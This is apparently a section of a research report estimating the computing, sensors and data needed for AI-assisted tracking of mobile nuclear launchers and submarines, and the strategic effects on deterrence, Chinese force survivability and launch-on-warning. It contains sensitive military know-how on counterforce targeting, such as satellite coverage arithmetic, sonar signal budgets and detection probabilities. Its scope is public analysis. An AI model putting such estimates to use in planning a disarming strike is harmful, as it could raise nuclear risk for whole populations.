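The figure for Grok-3 comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the training compute of notable models. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Training it took more than 16,000 times as much computing as training the largest TESSERA model. Epoch projects that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

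The satellite models in the table are civilian, and most work at resolutions too coarse to show a launcher clearly. The largest public project with sharper images may be by Wickrema and colleagues (2025) at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* describes their training of models on more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) pixels of high-resolution commercial images, enough to cover the Earth's land more than one and a half times at half a meter per pixel. One training pass over 10¹⁵ pixels would take about 5×10²⁰ FLOP for the basic network and about 5×10²² for the network 100 times larger. Several passes with the larger network would take less than a hundredth of Grok-3's total.

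Some radar models also build on computing that others have already done. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) started with a network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on about 320,000 radar images. Inkawhich, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, took public models trained on general images and trained them further on radar data (*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, 2025). The resulting models clearly outperformed the first version of SARATR-X, then the best radar model. An air force's own computing can therefore be a small part of the total used to develop its tracker.

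The estimate for searching images holds up less well. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) calculated in *geo-eval-harness* how much computing it takes to map buildings across a million square kilometers. A low-compute network needed about 4×10¹⁸ FLOP, 6 times the estimate for the basic network, and the most accurate one needed about 2.3×10¹⁹, 37 times the estimate. Their images had smaller pixels, at 0.38 meters, and their networks had to outline every building instead of giving one answer per tile.

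They also assumed a much lower chip speed of 2.56×10¹³ FLOP per second, based on measurements of a workstation accelerator doing more precise arithmetic. At that speed the two jobs would take 1.8 and 10.6 days, and the basic network would take seven hours instead of half an hour. Estimates of search time can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more, depending on the software and hardware. Even so, about 250 such chips could finish the longest of these jobs in an hour.

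Lehmann and colleagues also found that more computing brought only small gains. When outlining buildings, the most accurate network used 5.9 times as much computing as the low-computing one and scored 0.9 points higher on a 100-point measure of how well its outlines matched the real ones. Among 34 networks they compared on 14 tasks, computing per image had almost no relationship to rank. The network that used the most computing needed about 34 times as much per tile as the basic network, so none was as large as the hypothetical network in the first table.

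Ball and colleagues' models improved slowly with size. Their largest used about 700 to 800 times as much training compute as the biggest of the 395 runs, and the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A system that must find nearly every launcher might need that improvement. But the tests cover tasks such as mapping crops and land use, so they don't measure how much a larger model would help find a launcher under a net.

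### Tasks that could need much more

Recognition is only one part of a tracker. A radar satellite, for example, records echoes, and a computer has to turn them into an image before a network can search it. Fast methods based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies, might use about 500 FLOP per pixel. The basic network uses about 160,000 FLOP per pixel, so forming the image adds a negligible amount of computing.

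A slower method, backprojection, adds up the contribution of every radar pulse to every pixel, which can give sharper images when the satellite's path is irregular. With 20,000 pulses and 50 FLOP for each, it uses a million FLOP per pixel. Forming images of a million square kilometers would then take 4×10¹⁸ FLOP, about six times as much as searching them with the basic network. One accelerator running at the same speed would still finish in less than three hours, though this kind of calculation usually runs more slowly than a neural network.

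Developers can also use computing to make up for missing training examples. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a program that produced 21,600 artificial radar images of targets in less than 10 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, a million images would take less than eight hours. However, according to the paper, networks trained on artificial images tend to do poorly on real ones because the simulation misses some features of real images. A more detailed simulation might narrow the gap, but it would take more computing, and developers would need to know the target and its surroundings well enough to model them.

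The amount of computing needed to simulate ocean sound depends mostly on how the physics is simplified. Many models follow sound through a vertical slice of the ocean. Such a slice might be 100 kilometers long and 4 kilometers deep, with calculation points spaced 50 meters apart along its length and 1 meter apart in depth. At 100 FLOP per point, simulating one frequency takes 8×10⁸ FLOP. A million simulations with 100 frequencies each would take 8×10¹⁶ FLOP, which one accelerator could do in a few minutes.

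A full simulation in three dimensions takes far more computing. At 100 hertz, sound has a wavelength of about 15 meters in water, so a grid with ten points per wavelength needs a point every 1.5 meters. A box 100 kilometers long, 100 wide and 4 deep would contain about 1.2×10¹³ points. Sound takes 67 seconds to cross the box, so the simulation needs about 130,000 time steps of half a millisecond. At 30 FLOP per point and step, that is about 5×10¹⁹ FLOP. Holding the grid in memory would alone require hundreds of accelerators. Doubling the frequency would multiply the computing by 16, because the grid becomes finer in all three directions and the time steps become shorter.

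A million simulations of that kind would need 5×10²⁵ FLOP, half the level that Grok-3 passed. A navy would have little reason to run so many, because it could use slices for most of the training data and run a few full simulations where the seabed bends sound sideways. The extra detail would also be wasted if the navy didn't know the shape of the seabed, the temperature of the water or the sounds the submarine makes.

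Planning for many drones can use almost any amount of computing. If each of 1,000 drones can choose among ten courses, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many for any computer to check one by one. Planners therefore look for a good plan rather than the best one. One approach is to use simulated hunts to train a small neural network to choose each drone's course. With 100 million hunts, 1,000 decisions per drone in each, and a network that uses a million FLOP per decision, training would take about 3×10²⁰ FLOP, plus the computing needed to run the simulations. A neural network 100 times larger would bring this to 3×10²². During a real hunt, the smaller network would use only 10⁹ FLOP each time it chose new courses for all 1,000 drones.

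A general vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, needs much more computing than a specialized network. It could act as an analyst, for example by explaining why a vehicle looks like a launcher or comparing it with written reports. Such a model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a small unit of text or image. With 100 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per tile, it needs 2×10¹⁴ FLOP per tile, 25,000 times as much as the basic network. Searching all 80 million tiles within an hour would take 1.6×10²² FLOP and about 11,000 accelerators. A model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers could need ten times as many accelerators.

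An analyst doesn't have to look at every tile, though. If a small network left as many candidate locations per square kilometer as the first Missouri network did, it would leave about 24,000 in a million square kilometers. The general model could examine those in a little over three hours on one accelerator, or in an hour on four. This works only if the small network detects the launchers, because the general model doesn't examine the tiles that the small network rejects.

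Processing a long history of each place also takes a lot of computing. The largest TESSERA model reads a whole year of camera and radar observations for every 10-meter square of land. Ball and colleagues estimate that one pass over all the world's land would take one H100 about 100 years at its maximum speed, or about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than 500 times the computing used to train the model. An attacker might want something similar at higher resolution, to notice fresh tracks or a garage door that has begun to open. Applying the same method to every half-meter pixel in a million square kilometers would take about 270 H100-years.

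Ball and colleagues reduced this amount of computing through distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce the output of a large one. The best of their small models has 44 million parameters and takes about 2 percent as much computing to run. It scored 0.593, only slightly below the large model's 0.608.

### Computing in orbit and at sea

Most of this work can run in a data center on the ground, as long as the data can get there in time. A satellite moving at about 7 kilometers a second and photographing a strip 10 kilometers wide at half-meter resolution would record 70 square kilometers, or 280 million pixels, every second. At 12 bits per pixel, that is about 3.4 gigabits a second before compression. Fetter and Sankaran put the capacity of a Starlink satellite at 20 gigabits a second, so a modern network could relay the images. One of the original Iridium satellites, at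 10 megabits a second, would have needed almost six minutes to relay each second of imaging.

The satellite could instead search the images itself and send down only the suspicious tiles. The basic network would need about 4.5×10¹³ FLOP per second to keep up. Fetter and Sankaran note that the chip in a 2023 iPhone can do 17 trillion operations a second, more than the fastest supercomputer of 2001. Eight such chips running at a third of their maximum speed would be enough. If the network flagged one tile in a thousand, the satellite would have to transmit only about 3 megabits a second.

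A satellite could not easily run the network that is 100 times larger. That would take about 11 accelerators like the H100. Each can draw 700 watts, so together they could draw almost 8 kilowatts, far more than a 110-kilogram SkySat could supply or cool. Radar satellites have even less power to spare, because the radar drains the battery. A phone chip could run the fast method of forming radar images, but backprojection at the same rate would take most of an H100.

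Distillation helps here too, because the owner can train a large network on the ground and send a small copy to the satellite. Ball and colleagues designed the smallest TESSERA model, which has about a million parameters, for devices with little computing power. It scored 0.560, while the original model, which is almost 2,000 times as large, scored 0.608.

At sea, the connection is usually worse. Microsoft's *Transforming sub-surface operations with data-driven decision support*, which promotes the company's services to navies, points out that crews often collect and process sonar data with little or no access to a data center. An array of 100 hydrophones, each taking 2,000 24-bit measurements a second, generates 4.8 megabits a second. An underwater acoustic link that carries 10 kilobits a second would take eight minutes to send one second of that data. Unless the array has a cable or a radio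 buoy on the surface, it has to classify the sound itself and send short reports.

Classification would need little hardware. For 100 beams, the basic network uses 8×10¹¹ FLOP per second, about 5 percent of the phone chip's maximum speed. Power is a bigger problem. If the chip and its electronics draw 5 watts, they use 3.6 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, which takes about 18 kilograms of lithium batteries. The network 100 times larger would need about 14 such chips and 250 kilograms of batteries a month. A simple detector that turned the network on only when it picked up an unusual sound could greatly reduce power use, but the system would miss any submarine too quiet to trigger the detector.

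Arrays with cables to shore avoid both limits, because the cable can carry power as well as data. A nuclear-powered attack submarine also has plenty of electricity for accelerators, although the crew must cool them without making the boat louder. An underwater drone that trails a submarine for a long time is the least able to run a large neural network, because its computer and propeller share one energy supply.

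## Which input limits a tracker: sensors, data, fusion or computing?

The main limit on tracking submarines is how far away sensors can detect them. For mobile launchers, the first limit is the number of satellites, followed by how well a network recognizes launchers and how often crews hide them. More computing alone would do little to improve tracking of either. It could have a much larger indirect effect if general AI systems made sensors cheaper and faster to design and build.

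An input is binding if more of it would improve tracking while everything else stayed the same. Several inputs can bind at once, and the binding input can change as a system grows. For example, a navy with ten hydrophones probably needs more of them, but once it has 10,000 it may need a better way to dismiss false alarms.

### More hunters, better hearing or more computing

In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding each missile submarine in a bastion. That time is proportional to the area they search, and it falls in proportion to the number of hunters, their speed and their sweep width. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

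| Change, with everything else fixed | Length of search |
|---|---|
| None | 180 days |
| Twice as many attack submarines | 90 days |
| Intelligence that halves each patrol region | 90 days |
| Signal processing that gains 3 decibels | 90 to 130 days |
| A hundred times as much computing, with a processor already near the statistical limit | 180 days |

Computing might supply part of the 3-decibel gain, because a larger network could come closer to the best possible detector. But the search assumes the hunters can hear a missile submarine at 10 kilometers, which may require a gain of much more than 3 decibels. For the Type 094 in the earlier sonar example, the transmission loss at 10 kilometers is 80 decibels, so the signal excess is 120 − 80 − 75 + 20 − 5 = −20 decibels.

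To make up 20 decibels, the navy would need about 100 times as many hydrophones, or a recording about 10,000 times as long. A one-minute recording would have to last about a week, and the submarine would move away in that time. If the processor already performs close to the best possible detector, using 100 times as much computing on the same minute of sound would barely improve detection.

Stefanick lists eight conditions that make it easier to track an unknown number of submarines. They include knowing how many there are, covering the area often, having several independent sensors and being able to move them, but not having more computing. A tracking algorithm also cannot change how often the sensors detect a submarine, how many false alarms they produce or how fast the submarine moves.

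Cold War experience also suggests that computing was not the main limit. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is one officer's recollection and may overstate what the fleet could do, but if he was right, the Navy did it with the computers of the time. Its submarines were quieter than the Soviet ones, and it had nearly twice as many attack submarines as it has now. It also had intercepted messages, because the United States had tapped several Soviet naval cables (Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, 2026).

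Labeled recordings matter more when there are many false contacts. If decoys doubled the search to 360 days, a classifier that let hunters dismiss each decoy in a tenth of the time would cut it to 198 days, which is nearly as good as doubling the number of hunters. The navy would need recordings of the decoys to train the classifier, but the other side might not use its decoys until a war.

Fusion can help when several sensors each receive a faint signal. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the optimistic case for fusion in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. AI would combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellite radar and underwater drone patrols, and pick out signatures that people would miss. He considers this an extremely hard technical problem.

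Fusion is difficult partly because the sensors have very different ranges. A magnetic detector with a range of 1 kilometer cannot help confirm a doubtful sonar contact 10 kilometers away until an aircraft carries the detector over it. Radar cannot help if the submarine is too slow and deep to leave a visible wake. In those cases, the fusion center has only one useful signal, and more computing power would not provide another.

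### More satellites, more examples or a larger model

For launchers, the input that limits tracking depends on the size of the satellite constellation. If 88 radar satellites have a given place in view 75 percent of the time, and a neural network recognizes 95 percent of the launchers in the images, the chance of detecting a launcher in the open at any moment is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71 percent. With 290 satellites, the place is in view 99 percent of the time and the chance rises to 94 percent, with most of the remaining misses due to recognition errors.

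| Change, with everything else fixed | Starting with 88 satellites | Starting with 290 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% |
| 44 more satellites | 83% | 95% |
| Better training examples, so the network recognizes 99% of launchers | 74% | 98% |
| A perfect network | 75% | 99% |

With 88 satellites, adding 44 more would improve detection more than even a perfect network would. With 290, the satellites are nearly always in position, so recognition becomes the limit. No known constellation of high-resolution radar satellites comes close to that coverage for a country the size of Russia.

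Better labels have so far improved recognition more than larger models have. The Missouri researchers removed most of their false reports by training extra networks on parts of an air-defense site. Lehmann et al. and Ball et al. gained little from much more computing. None of these tests involved mobile missile launchers, and a larger model might help more with partly hidden vehicles.

For moving-target radar, better software could matter as much as more satellites. In the Congressional Budget Office's simulations, the same large radars detected slow trucks far more often under ideal assumptions about signal processing than under cautious ones. That gain would require better methods of separating the truck's echo from the ground's, and running the old method on more chips would not be enough.

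Hiding limits tracking in every row of the table. If 30 percent of the launchers are in tunnels, a system with unlimited satellites and a perfect network can detect at most 70 percent of the force. To strike the others, the attacker needs a record of which tunnel each one entered, or a human source who knows. More labeled images would not help, because launchers in tunnels do not appear in them.

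### Secrecy, delay and trust

Combining the reports takes little computing, but they may belong to different organizations. One agency may intercept radio messages, another may operate the satellites, and the navy may run the seabed microphones. A source such as a tapped cable is useful only as long as the opponent doesn't know about it, so the agency that runs it has good reason to tell very few people. If that agency withholds a report from the fusion center that would have halved a patrol region, the search takes 180 days instead of 90.

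AI could reduce some of this friction. Pimpale notes that teams on large projects often don't know what other teams know, and that AI is good at writing documentation and summarizing results. A model could also give a submarine's captain a location to search without revealing where the information came from. But a system with access to every secret source would be an exceptional target for spies, so agencies might refuse to connect their most valuable sources to it.

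Delay matters much more for launchers than for submarines. By Li's method, a ten-minute wait for a report's approval would roughly triple the number of warheads an attacker needs for each launcher. A slow submarine moves less than a kilometer in that time. An attacker hunting launchers could therefore gain as much by removing a ten-minute approval as by closing a ten-minute gap between satellites.

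A president must also believe the tracker's report before acting on it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, the lawyer and former White House official Nikita Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She asked whether the president would accept this or doubt that the system was foolproof. A doubtful president might ask for confirmation, and the launchers would have moved by the time it arrived.

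Leaders under stress are also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Trusting a tracker too much would make a mistaken attack more likely without making the tracker more accurate.

### When computing could hold a tracker back

Computing is most likely to be the limit when a navy uses simulations to replace recordings it cannot get. A million full three-dimensional simulations of ocean sound would take about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 accelerators could run them in about two weeks, while 1,000 would need about four years.

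But the simulations would help only if simpler ones were not good enough and the navy had accurate data to put into them. If the navy had the wrong pump noise for a Borei-class submarine, a million simulations would teach the network to recognize the wrong sound. Beyond a certain point, measurements at sea again limit how well the tracker works.

An attacker could also run short of computing if it wanted a general AI model to examine every piece of every image, which could take thousands of accelerators. Using the model this way would be worthwhile only if it could recognize launchers that a small network had missed.

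### AI that designs the sensors

If hardware is the main limit, the most important use of AI may be to design and build more of it. Pimpale argues this in his two 2026 essays. He imagines that either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI between 2032 and 2038, and asks whether that country could use its lead to disarm its rivals.

The argument starts by assuming that AI will do most of the intellectual work in engineering. In the longer essay, Pimpale notes that current systems can complete software tasks that take a person an hour, with 80 percent reliability, and he expects systems of the early 2030s to handle tasks lasting several days. He calls automated hardware design more speculative because today's models reason poorly about physical objects. He attributes this to a lack of training data and expects AI companies to fix it once the skill becomes valuable.

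AI has already contributed to some research. Pimpale writes in his AI Frontiers essay that OpenAI has made discoveries in mathematics and physics, and that Anthropic is training its models on electrical engineering. But he notes in the longer essay that most assessments find little creativity in today's systems, which are better at applying what they know and following a line of reasoning.

These results are weaker evidence about sensor design, because a computer can check a program or a formal proof quickly, while engineers must test a new sonar array at sea.

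This use of AI would take far more computing than the tracker itself. Suppose each AI engineer runs on a model with 100 billion parameters and produces 100 tokens a second. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, each engineer needs 2×10¹³ FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them would need about 5,000 accelerators at the speed used earlier. The number could be ten times higher, because models often run less efficiently when they generate text. Training the model would take additional computing. A chip shortage could therefore slow this kind of research even if the attacker had plenty of chips for reading images.

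### Would cheaper engineering make tracking affordable?

Pimpale also assumes that intellectual work makes up most of the cost of military hardware. His AI Frontiers essay draws on the accounts of two companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent covers the physical labor, engineering and materials for making products and launching rockets.

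If AI made all research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall to between 31 and 51 percent of their current level, making hardware two to three times cheaper. To make it ten times cheaper, the companies would also have to cut production and launch costs by 68 to 80 percent.

Pimpale expects part of that saving to come from cheaper components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the price covers design and testing, which the manufacturer spreads over few units. But the plan depends on an attacker ordering hundreds or thousands of satellites, which would make the design cost of each small even without AI. Automating design would therefore save a smaller share of the cost than it would on a small order.

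The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, one side can build missiles more cheaply than the other can stop them. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the side with the interceptors.

The same comparison is less favorable to the attacker for tracking. Li calculated that radar-deflecting covers could raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. At about $1 billion each, the 29 extra satellites would cost about $29 billion. If AI cut that cost by 90%, they would still cost $2.9 billion, or $29 million for each launcher in a force of 100. A metal cover should cost far less, even for an army without AI.

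### Would the new sensors find submarines?

Pimpale agrees that no single technology would reveal all the submarines, and he suspects that better sonar processing alone would leave them with their current advantage. His argument relies instead on combining many sensors, including radar satellites that look for wakes, lasers that penetrate the water, magnetic detectors and drones. Much of the remaining work is software or simulation, which he thinks AI could do quickly.

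Cheaper satellites would solve the problem of coverage but not of weak signals. Even a thousand radar satellites would detect no wake above a submarine moving slowly and deep enough.

Cheap satellites would help more with lasers. Pimpale writes that lasers can detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface, and that an attacker could wait for a clear day. If clouds covered each of five patrol areas half the time, independently, all five would be clear on about 3 percent of days, or about one day a month. If clouds covered each area 80 percent of the time, this would happen about once in nine years. Neighboring seas often have similar weather, which would make such days more common, but the submarines could stay below 200 meters wherever the water was deep enough.

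Pimpale also discusses neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits constantly and that nothing can block. They pass through detectors almost as easily, so Japan's Super-Kamiokande uses about 50,000 tons of water to catch a few. Pimpale is encouraged by a recent experiment that detected neutrinos from a reactor using only 3 kilograms of detector material. But the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of distance, so a detector 100 kilometers away receives a millionth as many as one at 100 meters. He mentions quantum effects that might allow far smaller detectors, but says nobody knows whether such a detector is physically possible. If it is, AI research could matter more here than anywhere else, because the detector would not depend on sound, weather or the submarine's speed.

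Pimpale writes that AI research is "not the limiting factor" in tracking launchers. He thinks a state could already build the satellites to track trucks across a whole country, and that AI would only speed up manufacturing slightly, help combine images and make some unusual sensors practical. One such sensor, a laser satellite that detects exhaust gas, might locate a launcher inside a tunnel of metal mesh, which blocks radar but lets the gas escape.

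The defender could respond with sealed tunnels or electric launchers, both expensive. Pimpale's best argument about launchers is that even a successful defense could turn a cheap mobile force into a costly network of fixed shelters.

### Can the attacker move faster than the defender?

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could build a system for finding submarines in two to four years. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, even with advanced AI, so existing submarines might be vulnerable for several years.

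But the defender could respond before it had new submarines, by changing patrol routes, buying decoys or jamming the satellites. Pimpale expects an army to cover launcher roads with mesh and fabric within weeks or months. The attacker could avoid these responses only by building its system in secret. Pimpale suggests doing this by adding radar to a large communications constellation such as Starlink, which currently lacks the powerful transmitter needed. Stefanick, however, expects any serious effort to watch whole oceans from space to be highly visible.

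Pimpale also lowers the standard for tracking. In a surprise peacetime attack, most launchers would be in their garrisons and only a few submarines would be at sea. Missile defenses would then intercept whatever survived. The United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success, so the plan calls for about 100,000 more in orbit. Pimpale estimates they would cost roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each.

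That budget looks very low. At the Falcon Heavy's price of about $1,500 per kilogram, launching a 100-kilogram interceptor would cost $150,000 and leave $50,000 to build it. Today's star tracker alone would cost twice that remainder. Without such a defense, the attacker again needs to find almost every weapon, and the savings on sensors matter less.

### Delays that faster research would leave

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) make the main reply to such arguments in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*. They expect AI to improve tracking but not to make a state certain that it could destroy every weapon, because an attacker would still face physical limits, countermeasures, and the difficulty of fitting advanced AI into large military bureaucracies. They also point out that opponents could use their own AI to put false information into the channels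 that American intelligence monitors. Adding sources to a fusion system would then also add ways to deceive it.

Pimpale accepts some of these limits. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that also applies to research. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a project *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

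Suppose a satellite program takes six years, half for design and software and half for manufacturing, testing and launches. If AI does the first half ten times faster, the program takes 3.3 years. Even if design and software took no time, the program would still take three years. To shorten it further, the state would need more factories, test sites and rockets.

Manufacturing may be the hardest part to speed up. Pimpale calls it the biggest uncertainty in his account of submarine detection, because much of what factory workers know is not written down and AI cannot easily learn it. Similarly, Stefanick writes that China struggled for years to build advanced jet engines, which require technicians who can make and assemble parts to very precise tolerances. China eventually succeeded by concentrating money and people on the task. The same approach could work for sensors, but it would take as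 long as an industrial program.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not rule out a sudden change. They write that fully automated AI research could produce much more powerful systems, which might threaten nuclear deterrence in ways nobody can yet predict. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy also accepted that a state might briefly gain a tracking advantage, as the United States did in the Cold War. Their confidence that opponents will respond in time depends on AI progressing slowly enough.

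Testing would remain a problem even then. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that an attacker would have to rehearse thousands of steps without provoking its opponent into striking first. The attacker would also need about 3,000 independent tests in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, or about 300 for a failure rate below one in a hundred.

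A system that predicted the location of each of 100 launchers once a day could make 3,000 predictions in a month, but the attacker could check them only if it already knew where the launchers were. The attacker could instead test the system on its own trucks, with American crews imitating Russian ones. Russian crews might hide differently in a real crisis, so these tests might not show whether the system could find them.

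## Does the fear of being tracked matter before tracking works?

Fear of being tracked can matter long before tracking works, because nuclear states plan for what an opponent might be able to do. A government that thinks its launchers have become easier to find may build more of them, disperse them earlier in a crisis or prepare to fire on warning of an attack. An attacker's doubts about whether tracking works make a deliberate disarming strike unlikely, but they don't prevent these reactions. There is good evidence that China worries about whether its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, but much less evidence that AI is the reason.

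### Losing weapons and losing confidence

A government loses confidence in the survivability of its nuclear force when it believes an opponent has become able to destroy more of it, whether or not that is true. In the 1980s, the United States combined more accurate missiles, submarine hunting and plans for missile defense into what Paul Bracken's FPRI report calls a theoretical first-strike capability. The missile defense never worked as planned, but Bracken writes that the combination caused paranoia and dangerous operating practices in Moscow.

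Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They describe three workshops that the RAND Corporation held in May and June 2017 to discuss how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including AI researchers, nuclear weapons specialists and government officials.

At the second workshop, nuclear specialists were more impressed by AI than some AI experts were. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on networks that generate realistic fakes, disagreed because its members thought states could always use such networks to mislead the tracker.

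Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Participants agreed that the riskiest time would be just after AI made a new capability possible, before anyone understood its limits.

The workshops are evidence of what some experts found plausible in 2017, not of how governments behave. Many participants in the first workshop worked at RAND, and Geist and Lohn suspect that the AI engineers who attended were more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues.

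### How a frightened state might respond

Bracken expects the most common response to be building more missiles. This works even against a good tracker, because a larger force has more launchers left after the same share is destroyed. But building them is slow and easy for rivals to see, so rivals may build more weapons in return.

Dispersing launchers is much quicker. But Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so could provoke the attack they were dispersed to survive. Loading warheads onto the missiles would raise the danger further. A government might also disperse a few launchers to show resolve, and its opponent would have to guess whether it was signaling or preparing for war.

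A state can also plan to launch on warning, firing after its sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. Geist and Lohn describe how Russia moved in this direction. Around 2000, it planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Its leaders seem to have changed their minds because they feared for the mobile missiles, and Russia invested in a new silo missile, Sarmat, that would be unlikely to survive an attack without active defenses.

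A simple calculation shows how fear affects the decision to launch. Suppose a leader thinks a warning has probability *r* of being real, and that the attacker's tracking has probability *q* of working well enough to destroy the force. Launching at once carries a 1 − *r* chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, while waiting carries an *r* × *q* chance of losing the force. A leader who considered these outcomes equally bad would launch if

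*r* > 1 / (1 + *q*)

A leader who gave tracking a 10 percent chance of working would need to be 91 percent sure that the warning was real. One who gave it a 90 percent chance would need to be only 53 percent sure. If the leader considered a mistaken war ten times worse than losing the force, the figures would be 99 and 92 percent. The formula uses the leader's belief about tracking, so a false belief has the same effect as a true one. Warnings can also be false, as in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported an American attack that did not exist.

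Fear can also make delegated or automated launch more attractive. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most worried about their second-strike forces would be most willing to accept the risks of automation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the main precedent, a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker.

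Perimeter was designed for the fear that an attack would kill the leaders. It would not help a state whose launchers had already been destroyed. If an enemy could track the launchers well, automation would have to make the launch faster, which would leave people less time to notice a false warning.

A new automated system would not prove that its owner feared being tracked, because a state might also automate its forces to make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with British members of Parliament and two samples of the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. They found some evidence, though it was inconsistent, that respondents took an automated nuclear threat more seriously than one under human control.

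### How many Chinese missiles would survive?

China is the best test of these ideas because it lived with a vulnerable nuclear force for decades and is now expanding it quickly. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled a Soviet attack on China's nuclear forces in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three years, and concluded that China had set a very low standard for effective deterrence. In a seminar summarized in the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, he explained that China had put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival.

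A rerun of Wu's model in CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from a Washington think tank, covers an American attack on China's intercontinental missiles in 2025 and 2035:

| Chinese missiles | Expected to survive |
|---|---|
| In silos, 2025 | None |
| In silos, 2035 | 2 or 3 missiles |
| Mobile, on high alert, 2035 | At most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result for silos. China is building about 350 new ones. If two American warheads aimed at each silo have a 99 percent chance of destroying it, three or four silos would survive. But the attack would use 700 of the roughly 970 warheads on American submarine missiles. CSIS notes that if the United States kept half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, attacking China would use too many of the remaining warheads.

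The result for mobile launchers is less certain because it depends on detection probabilities derived from Wu's study and on the assumption that American surveillance keeps improving. The model starts from an estimate of how well tracking works and calculates how many launchers would survive, so it can't show whether AI would make tracking work that well. It does show why China might disperse its launchers early in a crisis, since far fewer would survive if they were still in their peacetime garrisons.

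In a talk summarized by LLNL (2019), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Wu was more optimistic about China's future. Given China's economic and technical resources, he thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

### Why is China building more?

Chinese analysts cite fear of American technology as one reason for China's modernization. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, write that it is partly a response to American missile defense, submarine hunting and radar satellites that detect moving vehicles. They argue that whether China's weapons survive depends more on American intelligence than on the size of either arsenal.

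Even a small missile defense worries China because few of its warheads might survive a first strike. The United States has 44 to 64 interceptors. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors could engage only 16 warheads, a small share of China's whole arsenal. But if fewer than 30 warheads survived a first strike, as in the CSIS estimate, 64 interceptors could engage more than half of them.

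Li and Wu mention AI only briefly, when discussing uncrewed vessels that hunt submarines and again at the end, among technologies that may matter later. Most of the programs they discuss are decades old. Chinese scholars also have a reason to present the build-up as defensive, so their account is better evidence of which American programs worry them than of why China's leaders approved the new missiles.

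Other Chinese commentators have been more confident. In November 2020, a former Chinese colonel said China could now hit back after a first strike, according to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. The report also cites Chinese state media reports of 5,000 kilometers of tunnels for hiding and moving missiles.

Several other explanations fit the build-up. Kakihara (2026) lists four that scholars have proposed: securing the ability to retaliate, using nuclear weapons as a shield for control of the region, political ambition as a great power, and a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps alarm the other. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023) finds growing fear in Chinese debates that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, and attributes that fear to the changing conventional balance and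 new low-yield American warheads. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington think tank, argues that China wants to secure its second-strike force and avoid American coercion over Taiwan.

A larger arsenal can serve several of these purposes at once. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) describes two exercises about a war over Taiwan in which a larger arsenal made China's forces more survivable and let the Chinese teams threaten or carry out limited nuclear strikes. An outside observer could not tell from the number of missiles which purpose came first.

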